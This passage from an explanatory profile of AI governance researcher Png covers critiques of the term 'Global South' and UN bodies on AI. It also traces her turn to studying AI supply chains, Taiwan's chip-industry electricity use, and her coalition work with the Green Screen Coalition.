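For *Same Stereotypes, Different Term?*, Radiya-Dixit and Christin (2025) interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners about how people in AI ethics use the term "Global South", and found four recurrent problems. The term makes very different countries seem alike, and people often use it to mean that a place is backward in AI and regulation. It can also imply that people there don't understand technology, or that they are merely a market for products from richer countries. One interviewee, an Ethiopian working in Europe, said he was asked on an international panel about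 AI regulation in Africa, as if its more than 50 countries had a single policy. The organisers had included an African speaker, but their questions limited what he could usefully say.

A South African interviewee objected to China's use of the label "Global South" while the country was building internet infrastructure in Africa and influencing the terms. "Their Global South and our Global South is not the same," she said. A Black Brazilian thought that lower-caste Indians had more in common with Black Brazilians than either had with the white elite of São Paulo.

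Even so, 18 of the 20 had used the term in their own published material. Several said they needed it to reach Western audiences, journals and funders. The sample is small and contains only English speakers, so it can't show how common these views are.

Radiya-Dixit and Christin recommend naming particular regions and communities, and comparing them through a specific idea such as caste. This would improve some of Png's argument, since a policymaker learns more from "Kenyan data workers" or "countries without a connection point" than from "the Global South". But it would help less with her proposals for coalitions, because governments as different as those in the Group of 77 need some common name to bargain together.

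### What has changed since 2022?

The UN has moved closer to Png's diagnosis. UN ODET's *Who we are* warns that countries without enough resources could become "mere consumers of technology designed elsewhere". The evidence that many countries are left out is also better now. A 39-member UN advisory body on AI began work in October 2023. Its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none of the seven prominent international AI initiatives outside the UN that it examined.

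In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and in February 2026 it approved the panel's 40 members, with the United States voting against. The members serve as individuals and come from all regions, and one of the two chairs must be from a developing country. Poorer countries also had a say in creating the panel, since they hold most of the seats in the General Assembly. Some have diplomats who specialise in AI; for example, the NUS Centre for International Law's *Speakers Moderators and Presenters Profiles* (2025) lists Tony Oweke, of Kenya's mission to the UN, as a multilateral negotiator on the subject. There is no sign that Png's paper influenced the panel's creation.

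By Png's test, the panel is a partial advance. Its members can help choose the evidence about AI that governments discuss, so researchers from poorer countries gain some control over the agenda. But the panel only assesses evidence. It cannot make rules for companies or governments, and it has no money to distribute for computers or research.

In 2026 Guterres called for a global fund to help developing countries build their capacity in AI, according to UN ODET's *News and Resources*. Such a fund could pay for skills and equipment, but its effect on power would depend on who controlled the grants. One interviewee told Radiya-Dixit and Christin about researchers in Mali who were building translation software with data from their own communities. The researchers were turned down for a grant meant for such groups, while a researcher from London got money from the Gates Foundation to go and collect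 the data.

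## How did her research turn to AI supply chains, and what does she do now?

Png began her doctorate in 2018 by studying representation in AI governance, then moved to technology and environmental justice, and now studies the AI industry's supply chains. No title or abstract of her thesis is public, so this account relies on her descriptions of herself in short profiles.

| Where the profile appeared | Date | How it describes her research |
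|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | March 2019 | Geographic and epistemic representation in AI governance and ethics |
| International Curators Forum | Mid-2020 or later | AI governance and coloniality |
| Oxford Internet Institute, earlier version | 2022 or later | Technology justice, environmental justice and decoloniality |
| Oxford Internet Institute, current version | After the earlier version | AI industry supply chains |
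| Data & Society | About mid-2026 | The geopolitics of AI supply chains, including physical infrastructure and critical minerals |

Neither Oxford profile is dated, but their order is fairly clear because Png was a DeepMind consultant when one was written and had left the company by the time of the other.

The new wording may exaggerate how much her work has changed, because people tailor such profiles to their readers, and an arts organisation's readers may care more about coloniality than about geopolitics. Her Oxford page also no longer lists "decolonisation theory" or "critical data studies" among her research interests, though the whole list is now shorter.

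Png hasn't published an explanation for the change, but her 2022 paper, which already discussed minerals and data centres, suggests one. She may have begun studying the places where the harms occur because she doubted that a seat at international meetings would end them. Her background in ecology probably made the move easier.

### What supply chain researchers study

Melissa Gregg, a researcher formerly at Intel, describes much of the chain in her essay *In Chips We Trust*, which covers the environmental effects of making hardware. Manufacturers refine sand into silicon, form it into thin discs called wafers and print circuits on them. They then cut the wafers into chips and package them for sale. Making the chips also takes metals, hazardous chemicals and a lot of water. Some chips go to data centres that train and run AI models.

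At each stage, researchers ask who owns the site, who works there, what it uses up and what it leaves behind. Companies keep much of this secret, so researchers often piece it together from public records. A study by Josh Lepawsky, which Gregg cites, compared the locations of current and planned chip plants with forecasts of water scarcity.

The history of Silicon Valley shows why they follow the whole chain. In the 1970s and 1980s, long-term studies established that some solvents and other chemicals used in electronics factories harmed people. Activists won stronger regulation, but companies were also moving production to Mexico and Southeast Asia, so the activists had to follow. A study of California alone would have shown an improvement, even if some of the danger had only moved elsewhere.

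Gregg also thinks that talk of a "chip war" between the United States and China draws attention away from pollution. In 2022 Congress approved about $52 billion to support American chipmaking, largely on national security grounds. Politicians have since tended to treat environmental rules as an obstacle to building the factories. Png seems to share this interest in how security arguments affect the industry. She listed "antimilitarism" among her themes in one profile and, in a later one, "critical security studies", a field that examines whose safety security policies protect and who bears the burden.

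At the mining end of the AI supply chain, Png works on critical minerals, which governments consider essential to their economy or defence and fear losing access to. In 2023, for example, China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips.

Lithium is a more familiar example, but its connection with AI is weaker. About 60% of the world's known lithium is in Latin America, mostly in Argentina, Bolivia and Chile, according to *This New Fund's Working at the Intersection of Climate Justice* (Ramirez, 2024). Companies extract much of it from salty groundwater, which uses a lot of water in dry places and can contaminate local supplies. But most lithium goes into batteries for electric cars and other products, and data centres use it mainly for backup power, so nearly all lithium mines would probably stay open without AI. Supply chain researchers have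 the same difficulty linking many other materials to one industry, because mines rarely supply only one.

Studying the supply chain also shows where a country might have bargaining power. A government that controls a mine can withhold its minerals, which gives it leverage that a delegate at a meeting on AI ethics usually lacks. This power varies along the chain because mineral deposits such as Chile's lithium can't be moved, but a chip company that dislikes one country's rules can build its next plant in another.

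### Taiwan as an example

Png works in Taiwan, among other places. The figures here come from other researchers and provide context for her subject.

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. Taipower, the state-owned electricity company, expects the chip industry to use about 52 billion kilowatt-hours in 2026 and 110 billion in 2035, according to TrendForce's *AI Demand Drives Semiconductor Electricity Consumption to Double Over Ten Years* (2026). The industry's share of Taiwan's electricity would rise from about 18% to 30%. Hong Kong China News Agency's *台當局估2030年半導體產業用電佔比近25%* (2026) reports that officials expect chipmaking to add more to electricity demand over the decade than AI data centres will. Counting only the electricity that data centres use would therefore miss much of AI's effect on Taiwan.

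These totals include chips for phones, cars and everything else, so AI accounts for only part of them, but that part is growing fast. Greenpeace East Asia estimates that worldwide electricity demand for making AI chips could grow as much as 170-fold between 2023 and 2030, from a very low starting level.

Most of Taiwan's electricity comes from coal and gas, which pollute the air. *Clean chips, clear air*, a CREA study with Greenpeace as a partner, estimated the health effects of the electricity that Taiwan's electronics manufacturers will use in 2030. If the companies bought renewable power at the 2023 level, the pollution would be linked to about 90 early deaths, 277 children with asthma and almost $500 million in economic damage that year. The deaths would be a small part of the roughly 200,000 in Taiwan each year, but the people who breathe the pollution are often not the ones who profit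 from the chips. The industrial port city of Kaohsiung would suffer $114 million of the damage, more than any other area.

CREA calculates that a faster move to renewable power by TSMC, Micron and UMC, three large chipmakers in Taiwan, could save about 41 lives a year. TSMC, the largest, aims to use 60% renewable electricity by 2030, but the share at its Taiwanese plants in 2025 was 11.4%, according to its *A Practitioner of Green Power*. Renewable power is scarce in Taiwan, so if TSMC bought electricity from existing wind farms, other customers would have to use more gas. The health benefits therefore depend on whether its purchases lead to new wind and solar farms.

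It is also uncertain who will pay for the new power stations and cables. In March 2026 officials froze the average electricity price despite Taipower's large losses, which had reached NT$367 billion by the end of May. The public may eventually have to cover these losses. The economics ministry said in 2025 that industrial users were already paying roughly what their electricity cost. But the average price they pay may not cover the extra cost of supplying a new chip factory, which can need its own substation and a very steady supply. Taiwan's legislators have discussed making large users install some of their own generation and storage.

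Like South Korea, Taiwan is a former Japanese colony that doesn't fit easily into Png's earlier contrast between North and South, since the most powerful countries depend on its chips. Gains and harms also differ between groups within Taiwan, and a researcher studying the supply chain can examine those differences without first classifying Taiwan as North or South.

### The Institute for Advanced Study

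Png continued to study this subject at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where she was a research associate in the School of Social Science. She worked on global AI governance, the geopolitics of AI supply chains and critical minerals.

The Institute for Advanced Study still lists her as a current associate, but her newer Data & Society profile describes this as a past post. The newer profile is probably right, because the institute's page describes what she "will research" and so seems to date from the start of her stay. Neither page gives dates for the post, and no work from it appears to have been published. By the time she arrived, her work for DeepMind had ended and she was already building alliances in Taiwan, Brazil, Chile and Costa Rica.

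### The Green Screen Coalition

Png now has what she calls a strategic role in the Green Screen Coalition. The coalition brings together people who work on digital rights issues, such as privacy and surveillance, and people who work on climate justice, which concerns who suffers most from climate change and who should pay for it. Both groups have an interest in data centres and mines, but they have usually had separate funders.

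The coalition consists of funders and practitioners. Green Web Foundation's *Green Screen Catalyst Fund open now* lists seven member organisations, including the Ford Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation, the Internet Society Foundation and the critical infrastructure lab, a research group. The coalition began in 2020 as an informal discussion among a few funders, according to Mozilla Foundation's *The Green Screen Coalition Announces its Catalyst Fund Cohort*.

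Png's first dated connection with the coalition is a grant from May 2024, when she was among 15 recipients who shared almost $400,000 from its Catalyst Fund for year-long projects. Other recipients included Friends of the Earth and a coalition of Latin American feminist activists. Ramirez names Png as a recipient but does not describe her project. An equal share would have been about $27,000, enough for some travel and research but not for a large study.

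She now builds coalitions in Taiwan, Malaysia, Brazil, Chile and Costa Rica. She doesn't explain the choice of countries, but together they cover much of the supply chain. Taiwan makes chips, and Malaysia is one of the places American companies moved chip production to. Costa Rica has had an Intel plant that assembles and tests chips. Chile has lithium and a growing number of data centres, whose water use has led to disputes with local people. In Brazil, the organisation Coding Rights studies how demand for metals encourages illegal mining in the Amazon.

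People in these countries could learn from one another. A Chilean group that has forced a company to disclose a data centre's water use could show a Malaysian group which documents to ask for. Such alliances can also include people whom the UN leaves out. Taiwan, one of the most important places in the AI industry, has no UN seat, so a coalition of governments, which Png favoured in 2022, would have trouble including it.

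There is little public evidence of what her alliances have achieved. The coalition as a whole has been more visible. Before the AI Action Summit in Paris, it helped write *Within Bounds* (2025), a statement signed by more than 90 organisations. The statement demanded that AI stay within planetary boundaries, the limits beyond which human activity could destabilise the Earth's natural systems. It is unknown whether Png contributed to it.

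The coalition also faces the paradox of participation that she described in 2022, because its funders are mostly American and European. In Branch's *Navigating the interstices of digital rights and climate justice as a funder*, a funder who attended the coalition's event in Costa Rica acknowledges that grantmakers can change a discussion in ways that don't help the communities present. The funder found the event useful because grantmakers could hear directly from the people doing the work.

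The Catalyst Fund reserved 70% of its money for projects by communities in what it calls the Global Majority, or in close partnership with them. This shifts some resources to those communities, although the funders still choose the recipients. The coalition also relies on grants, including $250,000 from the Ford Foundation, one of its members, for its work from July 2025 to June 2027, according to the foundation's *Core support for Ariadne's Green Screen Climate Justice and Digital Rights Coalition* (2025).

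### Data & Society and earlier roles

Png is also an affiliate of Data & Society, where she calls herself a facilitator and investigative researcher. This description suggests that organising people is now as much a part of her work as writing papers. She also arranges what she calls "Afro-Asian diasporic dialogues", in which cultural workers and organisers from these diasporas discuss politics and knowledge.

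Png's earlier Oxford Internet Institute profile, from 2022 or later, lists her as a social impact adviser to the language model company Cohere. Her newer profiles don't mention Cohere, so the role has probably ended, though a short biography can omit a current job. What she advised on is not public.

She also developed a programme called Deep Sustainability AI at the London School of Economics. The work had ended by the time of the same profile, but its dates are unpublished, and it is unclear whether the programme was a course, a research project or something else.

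By mid-2020 or soon after, she was organising with Black in AI, which supports Black researchers in the field, and with Radical AI, a network concerned with how AI affects the distribution of power. Her recent profiles mention neither group, so it is unclear whether she is still active in either.

Her work with Rhodes Must Fall Oxford seems to be in the past, since the International Curators Forum credits her with helping to organise the campaign's 2020 revival. The campaigners wanted Oriel College to take down its statue of Cecil Rhodes, who made a fortune from diamond mining in southern Africa and used his power to extend British rule there. The college's governing body said in June 2020 that it wished to remove the statue, but decided the next year to leave it up because of the cost and legal difficulties. Png published *Decolonial AI* in the summer of the 2020 protests.

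### The doctorate

Png is still a doctoral student. Her mid-2026 Data & Society profile describes her as "completing her PhD", and the Oxford Internet Institute gives no end date for her studies. There is no public record of a submitted thesis or a newer position.

In October 2026, it had been eight years since she started her doctorate. Part-time doctoral students at Oxford usually take six to eight years, so this is long but not extraordinary for someone who has also held several other posts. The university normally puts finished theses in its online archive, but students can delay public access, so she could finish some time before anyone outside Oxford can read her thesis.
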